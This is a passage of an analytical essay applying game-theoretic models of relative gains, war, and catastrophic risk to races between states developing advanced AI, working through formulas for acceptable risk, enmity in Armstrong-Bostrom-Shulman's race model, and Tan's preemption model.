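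Arming costs money even when it works, so two states that match each other's spending might both want to limit it. In Fearon's 2018 model, states can cooperate by limiting their military competition, but a "war constraint" rules out arms levels at which one of them would rather attack than keep the agreement. When this constraint is tight, states must spend heavily on arms even if both would like to spend less.

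### When a victor can eliminate its rival

An attacker has to consider how long its victory will last as well as how much the fighting will destroy. *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace* (Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens, 2023) examines this with a model in which two countries compete over a resource in every period. Each chooses how much to arm, and its chance of winning a war is its share of the two countries' total arms, so a country with 3 units against its rival's 1 wins 75 percent of the time. After seeing each other's arms, the countries either divide the resource in proportion to their arms or fight, which destroys part of the resource.

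Each country has to care about relative strength because it determines its share of the resource, even though neither values a lead for its own sake. Suppose, for illustration, that the resource is worth 20 and a unit of arms costs 1. If neither country arms, each gets 10. But a country that bought even a tiny amount of arms while its rival had none could claim all 20. In a single period, the only stable result is that each country buys 5 units, gets half the resource, and has 5 left after paying for its arms. Both would have been better off if neither had armed, so the game resembles the prisoner's dilemma.

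Keohane's answer to that dilemma, repetition, also works here, so countries that care enough about the future can remain unarmed. Caro-Burnett and colleagues point out that history contains far more arming and war than this result suggests. Their model rules out failed diplomacy as an explanation by assuming that countries never settle into an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which neither gains by departing alone) if another would be better for both.

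They then add a randomly occurring opportunity for the winner of a war to eliminate the loser at a further fixed cost. If elimination is permanent, a higher f, the weight that a government gives to the next round, makes disarmed peace harder to sustain. This reverses the earlier result, in which a higher f made cooperation easier.

The reversal is easy to see in a simplified case. A country that has just won a war can share the resource with its rival from now on, getting 10 in each round, or eliminate the rival and get 20. Elimination is worth an extra 10 in every later round:

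10f + 10f² + 10f³ + … = 10f/(1 − f)

At an f of 0.5 this is 10, and at 0.9 it is 90. If elimination costs 50, only the more patient country will eliminate its rival. In the full model, once elimination is possible, open war with very high levels of arming becomes unavoidable as countries become extremely patient. Lasting disarmed peace follows, because the victor has no rival left to fight.

The victor's benefit is limited if the loser eventually recovers. In the simplified case, if the rival returned after three rounds, eliminating it would be worth less than 30 to even the most patient country, so a cost of 30 would prevent it. Caro-Burnett and colleagues find that when elimination is temporary and costly enough, moderately patient countries can sustain cooperation, sometimes permanently and sometimes in cycles of peace, arming and war. They compare such recoveries with Napoleon's return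 from Elba and Iraq's decade of rebuilding after the 1991 Gulf War. Even when elimination is impossible, countries may arm heavily if the resource becomes more valuable. Caro-Burnett and colleagues suggest this happened over the Suez Canal in 1956.

The model assumes two countries with the same capacities and perfect information about each other, so it does not directly address a state's fear of an unequal agreement. But it shows that frequent contact and concern for the future are not always reassuring. A government that expected advanced AI to give the winner a permanent victory would be in a very different position from one that expected its rival to catch up within a few years.

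### Other sources of the concern

In their 1993 exchange, Grieco, Powell and Snidal disagreed about how much of the problem such models can explain. Grieco complained that Powell had left out other sources of sensitivity to relative gains, and accused Snidal of choosing assumptions that avoided the realist arguments altogether. Powell replied by discussing the value of alternative assumptions about preferences and constraints. Snidal offered another proof that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, and he said it did not depend on the assumptions that troubled Grieco.

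The strength of Grieco's objection to Powell depends on why states are sensitive to relative gains. Powell's method could quite easily accommodate a fear of losing bargaining power if the next negotiation replaced war in the model. A would still want only its own wealth, and its concern about the gap would still come from its constraints. Status is harder to accommodate, because a government that cares enough about status will refuse the deal worth 3 and 6 even if an attack is impossible.

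A sharp rise in the cost of an attack would therefore be a useful test. If a government still objected to its rival's larger gains, that would support Grieco's argument. The evidence will rarely be this clear, because governments may be slow to notice that they have become safer and may misjudge the cost of a war that nobody has fought.

John Mearsheimer made a different objection in 1994, quoted in the course notes *Chapter 5 Institutions (Week 5)*. He complained that Powell's and Snidal's accounts of when relative gains matter little are both "essentially realist arguments". In his view, they use familiar realist concepts and do not discuss how institutions might help states to cooperate. He added that relative gains could be a serious obstacle to cooperation but did not make it impossible. He was right that the threat of force is a realist idea. But Powell combined it with the neoliberal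 assumption that states want only absolute gains, so it seems rather arbitrary to credit either school with the result. Powell and Snidal both presented their work as building on elements of realism and neoliberalism.

### Whether the debate was well posed

Miller would prefer to drop the contrast between absolute and relative gains. He draws on Powell and on the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, who dismissed the debate because an "approach" cannot be tested empirically. Miller also objects to realists using anarchy to explain cooperation, because anarchy is constant and a constant cannot explain something that varies. Powell's model avoids this objection because the cost of fighting can vary between pairs of states and over time.

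Miller also complains that people confuse the division of a good with the benefits that may follow from agreeing on it. In 1993 China and India reaffirmed the status quo that China had largely imposed on their disputed border after their 1962 war. Miller considers this a relative loss for India, which got less than it wanted, while China kept what it had. Any goodwill that followed was a benefit of the agreement and did not change how the two had divided the territory.

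The distinction is useful, and the example of A and B contains both parts of it. The 20 that they could fight over is a fixed amount, so what one gains the other loses. The deal worth 3 to A and 6 to B is a dividend, from which both can benefit. But the size of each state's dividend affects how they will later divide the 20, so A has to consider both when deciding whether to sign. Miller's point counts equally against people who consider only the dividend and people who consider only the division.

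Wagner's criticism is harder to answer. Powell's reformulation replaces a dispute about assumptions with a testable claim that states will worry less about a rival's gains as the use of force becomes more costly. Testing it, however, requires a measure of that cost that does not depend on the decisions being explained. A scholar who infers from each refused deal that the cost of fighting must have been low can account for every case, just as one can by choosing a suitable k.

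## How much catastrophic risk a government accepts with and without a concern for relative gains

Whatever a government's k comes from, one can use it to calculate which risks the government will accept. With AI, the most serious of these risks may be one that rivals share. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, distinguish three dangers in a race to build AI far more capable than people. Two are familiar from earlier arms races: a rival may win, and the race may cause a war. The third is that humanity loses control of the AI systems, which could threaten its survival. Losing control would be a shared catastrophe, meaning a disaster that harms all states alike, whoever caused it.

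### A government that counts only its own gains

Suppose two states each value their present situation at 1, and a catastrophe would leave both with 0. One government is considering a risky AI project. If the project succeeds, it adds g to that state's value and h to its rival's.

Let δ be the probability of catastrophe. Holding back is worth 1 for certain. Going ahead is worth 1 + g if all goes well and 0 if it does not, or (1 − δ)(1 + g) on average. A government that wants only absolute gains goes ahead as long as this average is greater than 1. Its highest acceptable risk, the point at which it no longer prefers to go ahead, is

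δ* = 1 − 1/(1 + g)

If g is 0.10, δ* is 9.1 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, going ahead is worth 0.95 × 1.1, or 1.045, and the government proceeds. At 12 percent, it is worth 0.968, and the government holds back. The rival's gain, h, doesn't appear in the formula, so this government would accept the same risk whether its rival gained nothing or twice as much as it did.

Accepting a 9.1 percent risk for a g of 0.10 is less reckless than it may sound, because a g of 0.10 is a very large gain. It equals a tenth of the value of everything the catastrophe would destroy, including people's lives. Raising incomes by 10 percent would be worth much less.

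### Adding the gap

Grieco's formula, U = V − k(W − V), changes the value of success but not the value of the other two outcomes. The states are level if the government holds back, so its utility is 1 at any k. They are also level after a catastrophe, when both have 0. If the project succeeds, the government's utility is 1 + g + k(g − h), so

δ* = 1 − 1/(1 + g + k(g − h))

The table gives δ* for a project with a g of 0.10.

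| k | Rival gains nothing (h = 0) | Rival gains as much (h = 0.10) | Rival gains twice as much (h = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 9.1% | 0% |
| 3 | 28.6% | 9.1% | refuses even a safe project |
| 10 | 52.4% | 9.1% | refuses even a safe project |

A concern for relative gains therefore raises a government's tolerance of risk only when the government would gain more than its rival. It makes no difference when both would benefit equally, as with a medical discovery that both countries could use at once or an AI system that the rival would soon copy. If the rival would benefit more, a government with a high k is more cautious than one that wants only absolute gains.

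The states' starting positions matter too. Suppose that k is 3, that one state has 1 and the other 1.2, and that either could gain 0.10 while its rival gained nothing. The weaker state's present utility is 1 − 3(0.2), or 0.4, and success would double it, so it would accept a risk of 50 percent. The stronger state would accept 18.2 percent. If k were 0, the weaker state would accept 9.1 percent and the stronger 7.7 percent. Being behind makes the weaker state seem to have little to lose, even though its people are no worse off than in the earlier example.

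### A rival that goes ahead regardless

Governments often defend a risky policy by arguing that a rival will adopt it anyway. Suppose the rival will go ahead regardless. It will gain 0.10 if it goes ahead alone, and each government will gain 0.05 if both do. The rival's project already carries some danger, and the other government must decide how much extra danger to accept in order to join. This extra danger is the chance that joining causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened.

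Staying out leaves the government with 1 against its rival's 1.1, a utility of 1 − 0.1k. Joining leaves both with 1.05. The highest acceptable extra risk is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.1k)/1.05

The highest risk the government would accept is 4.8 percent when k is 0, 14.3 percent when k is 1 and 33.3 percent when k is 3. If the rival's project alone carried a 10 percent risk, a government with a k of 3 would join even if that raised the total risk to 40 percent. At a k of 10, staying out would be worth nothing to the government, so it would accept any risk below 100 percent.

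A strictly defensive government, whose k applies only when it is behind, is more cautious until its rival moves. If its rival is holding back, it will accept a risk of at most 9.1 percent to gain 0.10, whatever its k. But once the rival goes ahead, a defensive government with a k of 3 will accept the full 33.3 percent to avoid falling behind. Two such governments might stay cautious for years and then accept much more risk as soon as each believed the other had started.

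That belief may be mistaken. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) objects that no state is guaranteed to race, and that a state's restraint makes its opponents substantially less likely to do so. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Suppose the rival's project carries a risk of 10 percent, but the rival would hold back half the time if the other government did. A government with a k of 3 would then join only if the total risk were below about 22 percent, instead of 40 percent. Restraint becomes more attractive because it may keep the two governments level and spare them the danger of the rival's project.

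### Diminishing returns to wealth

So far g has been a gain in value, but much of AI's benefit would come as higher consumption, and a second car usually adds less to a person's welfare than the first. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) examines how this affects the trade-off between economic growth and the risk of human extinction. Its calculation includes no rival, so it shows how a government that wanted only absolute gains might choose.

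In Jones's simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and brings a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as 10 percent of yearly consumption is worth more than 1 percent of the value of a year of life, which means a year of life must be worth less than ten times yearly consumption. Jones estimated that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times their yearly consumption of $40,000. As people get richer, this ratio rises, and when it eventually reaches ten they should stop using AI.

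How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. With a coefficient of 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Society would then use the AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, at a 33 percent risk of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, it would stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total extinction risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk were 2 percent instead of 1, society would not use the AI at all in either case, because the trade breaks even when life is worth five times consumption, and it is already worth more than that.

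Jones also calculated the highest acceptable one-time risk, which corresponds to δ*, for several versions of what AI might bring.

| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a coefficient of 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much consumption can improve a life. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds that tolerance for a risk that builds up gradually is very low once the coefficient exceeds 1, almost regardless of how much AI accelerates growth. A promise of medical progress may be a much better argument for taking risks than a promise of wealth. Halving the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent doubles life expectancy, and Jones observed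 that this benefit is "in the same units" as the danger, since both are matters of survival.

A simpler calculation shows why the coefficient matters so much. Suppose a year of life at today's consumption has a utility of 6, and AI would cause a single, permanent tenfold increase in consumption. With logarithmic utility, the gain is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, so utility rises to 8.3 and δ* is 1 − 6/8.3, or 27.7 percent. With a coefficient of 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's, so utility rises only to 6.9 and δ* is 13.0 percent. Since utility can never reach 7, no amount of wealth would justify a risk above 14.3 percent. Jones's limit of 7.1 percent is half as large because consumption in his model grows by 2 percent a year even without AI, which makes holding back more attractive. By contrast, a 10 percent rise in consumption would justify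 a risk of about 1.5 percent at either coefficient.

### Why standing may keep its value

A country can become so rich that its government hardly values more consumption but still cares as much as ever about being ahead of its rival.

Suppose that the coefficient is 2 and that a government adds 1 to its utility if its country is clearly ahead. For a country at today's level of consumption, a tenfold rise would justify a risk of 13.0 percent for the wealth alone, and 24.1 percent if it also put the country ahead. If the country were already ten times richer, its utility would be 6.9, and the wealth from another tenfold rise would justify a risk of only 1.3 percent. Taking the lead as well would raise that to 13.6 percent, so nearly all of the rich country's tolerance for risk would come from its wish to lead.

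This result depends on giving the lead a fixed value. If the government instead applied k to the difference between the two countries' utilities, diminishing returns would shrink the value of a lead as well. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as AI meets more of people's needs, value will shift towards status and other things that stay scarce, which gives some reason to expect standing to keep its value. But their argument is about what consumers will pay for, and voters who buy scarce goods such as handmade furniture may not want their government to risk a catastrophe for national prestige.

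A concern for relative gains also makes safety seem more expensive. Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. If people faced that risk over two decades, spending 5 percent of national income a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending worked. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1 percent a year is worthwhile even if one places no value on future generations. But a state that pays for safety alone protects its rival for free and falls behind by the amount it spends. In Grieco's formula, each unit of that cost counts as 1 + k, so a government with a k of 3 would weigh the expense four times as heavily as one with no concern for relative gains. If both states paid equally, k would make no difference.

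### Enmity in a race for AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a well-known model of AI races that contains a quantity much like k. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80 percent chance of working and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

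A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the others. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) interprets an enmity of 0.4 to mean that another firm's victory is 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

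One can translate k into enmity, e, using the earlier project, which gives the winner 0.10 and the loser nothing. The winner's utility is 1.1 + 0.1k and the loser's is 1 − 0.1k. Dividing the loser's utility by the winner's gives 1 − e. When k is 3, this ratio is 0.7/1.4, so e is 0.5. Even when k is 0, e is 0.09, because a state that wants only absolute gains still prefers getting the 0.10 to getting nothing. Enmity therefore combines the value of the prize with the dislike of being behind, which are separate in Grieco's formula.

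Two teams that know nothing about their own or each other's capability will choose a safety level s at which neither gains by changing it slightly. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e if no disaster occurs, which has probability s, so the expected gain is esx/μ. The expected loss is x/2, because the extra danger matters only if the team wins, which it does half the time. The gain and loss are equal when s is μ/(2e), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(2e), or zero if μ is at least 2e.

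The table uses a μ of 0.5. In the last column, teams know one another's capabilities, so a leader needs to take only enough safety risk to keep the second team from overtaking it.

| k | Enmity (e) | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if teams know everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0% | 17% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 75% | 83% |

These risks are not the same as δ*. A government with a k of 3 that could secure the whole gain for itself would accept a risk of 28.6 percent, but two such governments end up with a risk of at least 50 percent. Each cuts its safety to get ahead, the other does the same, and neither gains an advantage. When they know nothing about their capabilities, full safety is worth an average of 0.75 to each government, and the race is worth 0.375. Some of the danger remains even at a k of 0. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn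 (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that firms may race even when achieving AGI has negative expected value.

Adding competitors increases the risk in this model. At an enmity of 0.25, five teams that know nothing face a 60 percent risk, while two such teams face none. Each of the five expects to win only one time in five, so it gives less weight to the danger of its own carelessness, while the benefit of cutting corners stays the same. Snidal found that a concern for relative gains matters less as the number of states grows, but he studied states that cooperate with many partners, and his result may not carry over to a contest that only one can win.

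Armstrong and colleagues left out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. In the example, a government would rather see both countries ruined than let its rival go ahead alone only if k were above 10.

### A rivalry coefficient without a catastrophe

Catalini and colleagues use a formula even closer to Grieco's. In their model, two economies compete over AI, and each wants to maximise its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a "rivalry coefficient" above zero. Dividing Grieco's formula by 1 + k gives the same expression, with ψ equal to k/(1 + k). A k of 1 corresponds to a ψ of 0.5, and a k of 3 to a ψ of 0.75. At a ψ of 1, only the gap between the two economies' capabilities matters.

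Catalini and colleagues conclude that each side will reduce safety to the minimum, because safety slows the growth of capability. But in this formula a state would make the same choice if ψ were zero, because it cannot lower its rival's capability by neglecting its own safety. They call the situation a prisoner's dilemma, but the formula by itself does not describe one when ψ is below 1. If both states slowed down by the same amount, each would lose 1 − ψ times that amount, so neither would want an agreement to do so.

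Catalini and colleagues mention catastrophe as a future danger but leave it out of the utility function, so in their model no risk could be high enough to make a government stop. Adding catastrophe to the function restores the earlier results. With the same values of 1 and 0.10 as before, a ψ of 0.75 makes holding back worth 0.25 and success worth 0.35. This gives a δ* of 28.6 percent, the same as for a k of 3.

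### If k is not constant

Powell's approach suggests that a government will ignore a gap too small to make an attack worthwhile. Suppose a government has a k of 3 but worries only about the part of a rival's lead that exceeds 0.05. If the rival would lead by 0.10, staying out is worth 0.85 instead of 0.7, and the highest acceptable extra risk falls from 33.3 to 19.0 percent. Treating k as constant can therefore overstate the risk a government will accept over a small lead.

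The division of the prize can also change how much rivalry matters. Bova and colleagues add a "Windfall Clause" to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, under which firms promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose that enmity is 0.5, the winner must give away half its profits, and firms consider these donations 40 percent as bad as a disaster. The effective enmity is then about 0.31, and a firm whose capability exceeded its closest rival's by 0.2 would choose a safety level of 0.64 instead of 0.40.

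States could make a similar promise to share the gains from AI. In Grieco's formula this would raise h, so it could reduce the danger without making either government care less about the gap. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise. This worry is surely greater for states than for firms.

### If catastrophe is worse than zero

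Valuing a catastrophe at 0 and the present at 1 may seem to understate the harm. Let the catastrophe be worth −D to both states. For a project from which the rival gains nothing, the highest acceptable risk becomes

δ* = (1 + k)g/(1 + (1 + k)g + D)

With a g of 0.10 and a D of 10, the government accepts a risk of up to 0.9 percent when k is 0 and 3.5 percent when k is 3. Both figures are far lower than before, but a k of 3 still makes the government accept about four times as much risk. Treating catastrophe as worse has the same effect as treating the gains as smaller, because the accepted risk depends only on the size of the possible gains compared with the possible loss.

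*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a race between two states, each of which can pause or carry on. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C. The paper presents a C above 1 as an advance on the model of Armstrong and colleagues, but the difference is partly one of scale. Rescaling the payoffs so that a catastrophe is worth 0 and winning safely is worth 1 gives an enmity of W/(1 + C). If W is 1 and C is 3, the enmity is 0.25, which the older model already allowed.

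Their results still show how bad a catastrophe has to seem (C) before governments hold back. Suppose two states are equally capable, W is 1, the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced, and racing adds enough speed that a state racing alone has an 82 percent chance of winning. By their formulas, a state will pause if C is at least about 1.6 when its rival pauses, but only if C is at least about 8.9 when its rival races. If W is 0.7, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A modest reduction in W, what the winner gains at the loser's expense, can therefore do as much to make a state pause as a large increase in the fear of catastrophe.

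*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats conquest by another state as equal to destruction by AI, though it concedes that states would probably prefer conquest. Ranking conquest above destruction could make racing more attractive. Suppose that winning a race is worth 1 to a state, catastrophe is worth 0, and an agreement is worth 0.75. A race carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe and otherwise gives each of two states an even chance of winning. If losing is worth 0, the race is worth only 0.475. If losing is worth 0.7, the race is worth about 0.81, which exceeds 0.75, so the agreement fails. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a milder defeat always reduces the danger, because a team that does not win has to accept another team's victory. How a government's fear of defeat affects its choices therefore depends on whether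 it can avoid defeat without racing.

### If nobody knows the risk

A government with a δ* still needs an estimate of δ to compare with it. Roussel and colleagues report median forecasts of about 5 percent for human extinction, use 15 percent themselves for a wider class of catastrophes, and cite a 31 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome from an older survey. For the one-sided project with a g of 0.10, every government in the earlier table would accept a 5 percent risk. At 15 percent, a government with a k of 0 would refuse and one with a k of 1 would accept. At 31 percent, even a government with a k of 3 would refuse. The estimates cover different outcomes, but they vary enough that two governments with the same k could easily disagree about whether to accept the risk.

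Policymakers may also express risk as a monthly rate. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to limit each leading AI company to a risk of, for example, 1 percent a month. Even under this limit, the risk accumulates. After nine and a half months it would reach the 9.1 percent that a government with a k of 0 would accept, while a government with a k of 3 could continue for nearly three years.

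Gan's main concern is that nobody knows how productive safety research is. In his scenario, without new safety knowledge, the final AI system would be about 57 times more dangerous than the monthly limit allows. His central estimate is that a company devoting all its computing power to safety would need 2.9 months to halve the danger, so meeting the limit would take at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months to do this if its country is to keep its lead. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as he estimates, no policy could meet both the limit and the deadline.

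The scenario starts with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. For a g of 0.10 that went entirely to one state, a government would accept that risk only if its k were at least 29. Gan finds that doing safety research first and then resuming development could reduce the risk to 8 percent, even if research were only just productive enough for this policy to work. That is slightly below the most that a government with a k of 0 would accept, though customers would lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

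Uncertainty matters most when a government can learn more before it decides. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 2 percent or 20 percent. A government with a k of 0 would refuse if it had to choose now, because the average risk is 11 percent. If a study could reveal the true figure, that government would go ahead at 2 percent and refuse at 20, so the study would be worth paying for. A government with a k of 3, seeking a one-sided gain, would go ahead at either figure, so it would have no reason to wait for the results.

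## Why states that care only about their own gains may still race

A government may also refuse to wait for better evidence because it expects its rival to act first. This is called preemption, and it does not require any wish to be ahead. It can happen between states that, like Powell's, want only absolute gains, even if both agree that the technology will probably do them more harm than good. The forum essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* disputes the popular form of this argument, which is that if we don't build it, they will, and that would be worse.

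### Tan's preemption model

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives the argument a mathematical form. Two states compete to deploy AGI. Deploying it costs I and brings a prize worth A if the AGI is safe, which has probability π. If it is unsafe, a catastrophe costs each state D. The state that deploys first is the leader, and the other, the follower, gets a share S of the prize. Their expected payoffs are

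Leader: (1 − S)πA − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπA − (1 − π)D

The follower saves the cost of deploying but suffers just as much from a catastrophe as the leader. Tan expects S to be close to zero because he thinks the first state with AGI would dominate the other militarily and economically. He assumes that π rises with the time spent on safety research. Under his formula, doubling that time would raise π from 0.8 to 0.96, so a state that rushes may give up a lot of safety.

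Suppose I is 1, S is 0, π is 0.8, A is 5 and D is 20. The leader then expects a payoff of 4 − 4 − 1 = −1, and the follower expects −4. A government that is sure its rival will deploy would rather lose 1 than 4, so it tries to go first. If D is 100 instead, the payoffs are −17 and −20, and leading is still better by 3.

Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's shows why D makes no difference:

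(1 − 2S)πA − I

The term (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs, so it drops out. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". The government is comparing two possible futures of its own, one in which it leads and one in which it follows, so the subtraction does not reflect a concern for relative gains, though it may look like one.

As long as S is below one half, moving first pays once the prize is worth more than

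I/((1 − 2S)π)

Going ahead is worthwhile in itself only if the leader's own payoff is above zero, which requires a prize worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π)

| Cost of catastrophe (D) | Prize needed for leading to beat following | Prize needed for deploying to beat no deployment by anyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 |

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because there each state tries to deploy first even though it expects to lose by doing so. A worse catastrophe widens this region but does not change the smallest prize for which states will race, which is 1.25 in every row.

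The proofs in the revised version of May 2026 contain two slips, neither of which affects this conclusion. The printed condition for the region to exist depends on the value of the prize, which cannot be right, since neither threshold does. Comparing the thresholds gives

D > IS/((1 − 2S)(1 − π))

If the follower gets nothing, any positive D is enough. If the follower gets a fifth of the prize, D must exceed about 1.7 in the example. The region's width is the upper threshold minus the lower one, and it grows by 0.25 for each unit increase in D. Tan reverses the subtraction, which would make the width shrink as D rises.

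D cancels, but the probability of catastrophe does not, because a catastrophe also destroys the prize. With a prize of 5, leading beats following whenever π is above 0.2, so a government that expected its rival to deploy an equally dangerous system would accept a risk of up to 80 percent. If nobody else were going to deploy, the highest risk it would accept (δ*) would be 16 percent when D is 20 and 3.8 percent when D is 100. In all these cases k, the sensitivity to relative gains, is zero.

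Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alarmed everyone, would not slow the race, because it would only raise estimates of D. This seems too pessimistic, because a serious accident would probably also lower estimates of π. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.4, moving first would require a prize of 2.5 instead of 1.25. That would not stop a race for a prize of 5, but it could stop a race for a prize between 1.25 and 2.5.

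### A state that thinks itself safer than its rival

D matters again when a government thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. If S is 0, leading is better than following by

π(own)A − I + D(π(own) − π(rival))

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". Suppose a government puts its own chance of building safe AGI at 0.80 and its rival's at 0.79. If D is 100, the premium is 1, which covers the whole cost of deploying, so the government would move first for any prize, however small. If it put its rival's chance at 0.70, the premium would be 10, and it would deploy even if AGI brought it no benefit. The governments most afraid of a catastrophe may therefore be the most eager to race. Tan attributes this reasoning to leaders of AI companies, such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, who have defended racing by claiming to be more careful than their rivals.

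The premium can also be negative, a case that Tan does not pursue. A government that put its own chance at 0.7 and its rival's at 0.8 would let the rival lead unless the prize was worth more than 15.7. If the two governments agreed on which of them was safer, a larger D would make one of them more patient. But when each thinks itself the safer one, a larger D adds to the pressure on both to race. They cannot both be right, so a credible comparison of their safety work might remove some of that pressure.

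### If both states can wait

Tan's result assumes that someone will deploy anyway, since the follower's payoff is defined for a state whose rival has already deployed. If neither state deploys, there is no catastrophe, so D is absent from that outcome and does not cancel out.

Suppose each state gets 0 if both wait. If both try to deploy, each has an even chance of becoming the leader, and only the leader incurs I. If the prize is 5 and D is 20, a state's expected payoffs are as follows.

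| | Rival waits | Rival tries to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| **Government waits** | 0 | −4 |
| **Government tries to deploy** | −1 | −2.5 |

The government does best by copying its rival. A race is stable because a state that waited alone would get −4 instead of −2.5. Mutual waiting is also stable, and both states prefer it to racing. The same is true throughout the suicide region, where the leader's payoff is below zero by definition, so neither state would gain by deploying while its rival waited.

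The size of the catastrophe now has a large effect. At a D of 20, a government does best to wait if it thinks the chance that its rival will wait is above 60 percent. At a D of 100, that chance only has to exceed about 8 percent, because deploying against a rival that waits would lower the government's payoff by 17. A larger catastrophe deters any government that isn't nearly certain its rival will deploy.

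Above the suicide region, the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma. With a prize of 8 and a D of 20, deploying alone is worth 1.4, so a state deploys even if its rival waits. If both deploy, each expects to lose 1.3. The dilemma ends at a prize of 11.25, where Tan calculates that someone adding up both states' gains and losses would approve deployment.

Tan replies that he is describing a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is the default. That assumption is reasonable for a government whose rival will accelerate regardless. But if the rival is racing for the same reason, each government is taking the other's acceleration as given when its own restraint might change it.

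Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons shows the same difficulty. He argues that D does deter a nuclear first strike, because a state that holds back survives. His threshold for striking first is the same as the threshold at which deploying AGI is worthwhile in itself when S is 0, so in his account the two cases differ only in what a state can expect if it waits. Tan accepts that a leader with reliable proof that its rival could not deploy for a long time would go back to weighing its own risk. He adds that monitoring could backfire near the end of a race, since a state that saw its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system first.

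Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* from similar premises. They assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that a race would make it more likely that great powers go to war, that humans lose control of the AI and that liberal democracy is undermined, so a state that wants to survive should prefer mutual restraint. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would. Dasdan (2025) notes in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that the political scientist Robert Jervis had already analysed arms competition this way in 1978, as a "stag hunt" in which a state prefers restraint if it expects restraint from others, as well as analysing it as a prisoner's dilemma.

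### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show when each description fits. In their model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one will develop AGI, and it gets A while the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both lose the same amount, again written D here. If only one accelerates, the other wins with probability x, which is below one half.

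A country that accelerates while its rival keeps to the baseline pace raises its expected share of the benefits by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain exceeds D, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than D, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain from accelerating alone is 2 before the shared cost.

| Shared cost (D) | Country's choice | Payoff if rival keeps to baseline | Payoff if rival accelerates |
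|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | Accelerate | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | Baseline | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | Accelerate | 5 | 3 |

Accelerating is always better when D is 1, but when D is 3 it is better only if the rival accelerates too. In the last column, accelerating is better by 2 at either value of D, because the rival has already brought the shared harm on both countries. Tan calls this the cancellation effect, and the government he describes acts as if the rival were certain to accelerate.

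Even there, D cancels only because one accelerating country is enough to cause all of the shared harm. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might be more dangerous than one. In the example, if the second country's acceleration added more than 2 to the shared harm, that country would do better to hold back even while its rival raced.

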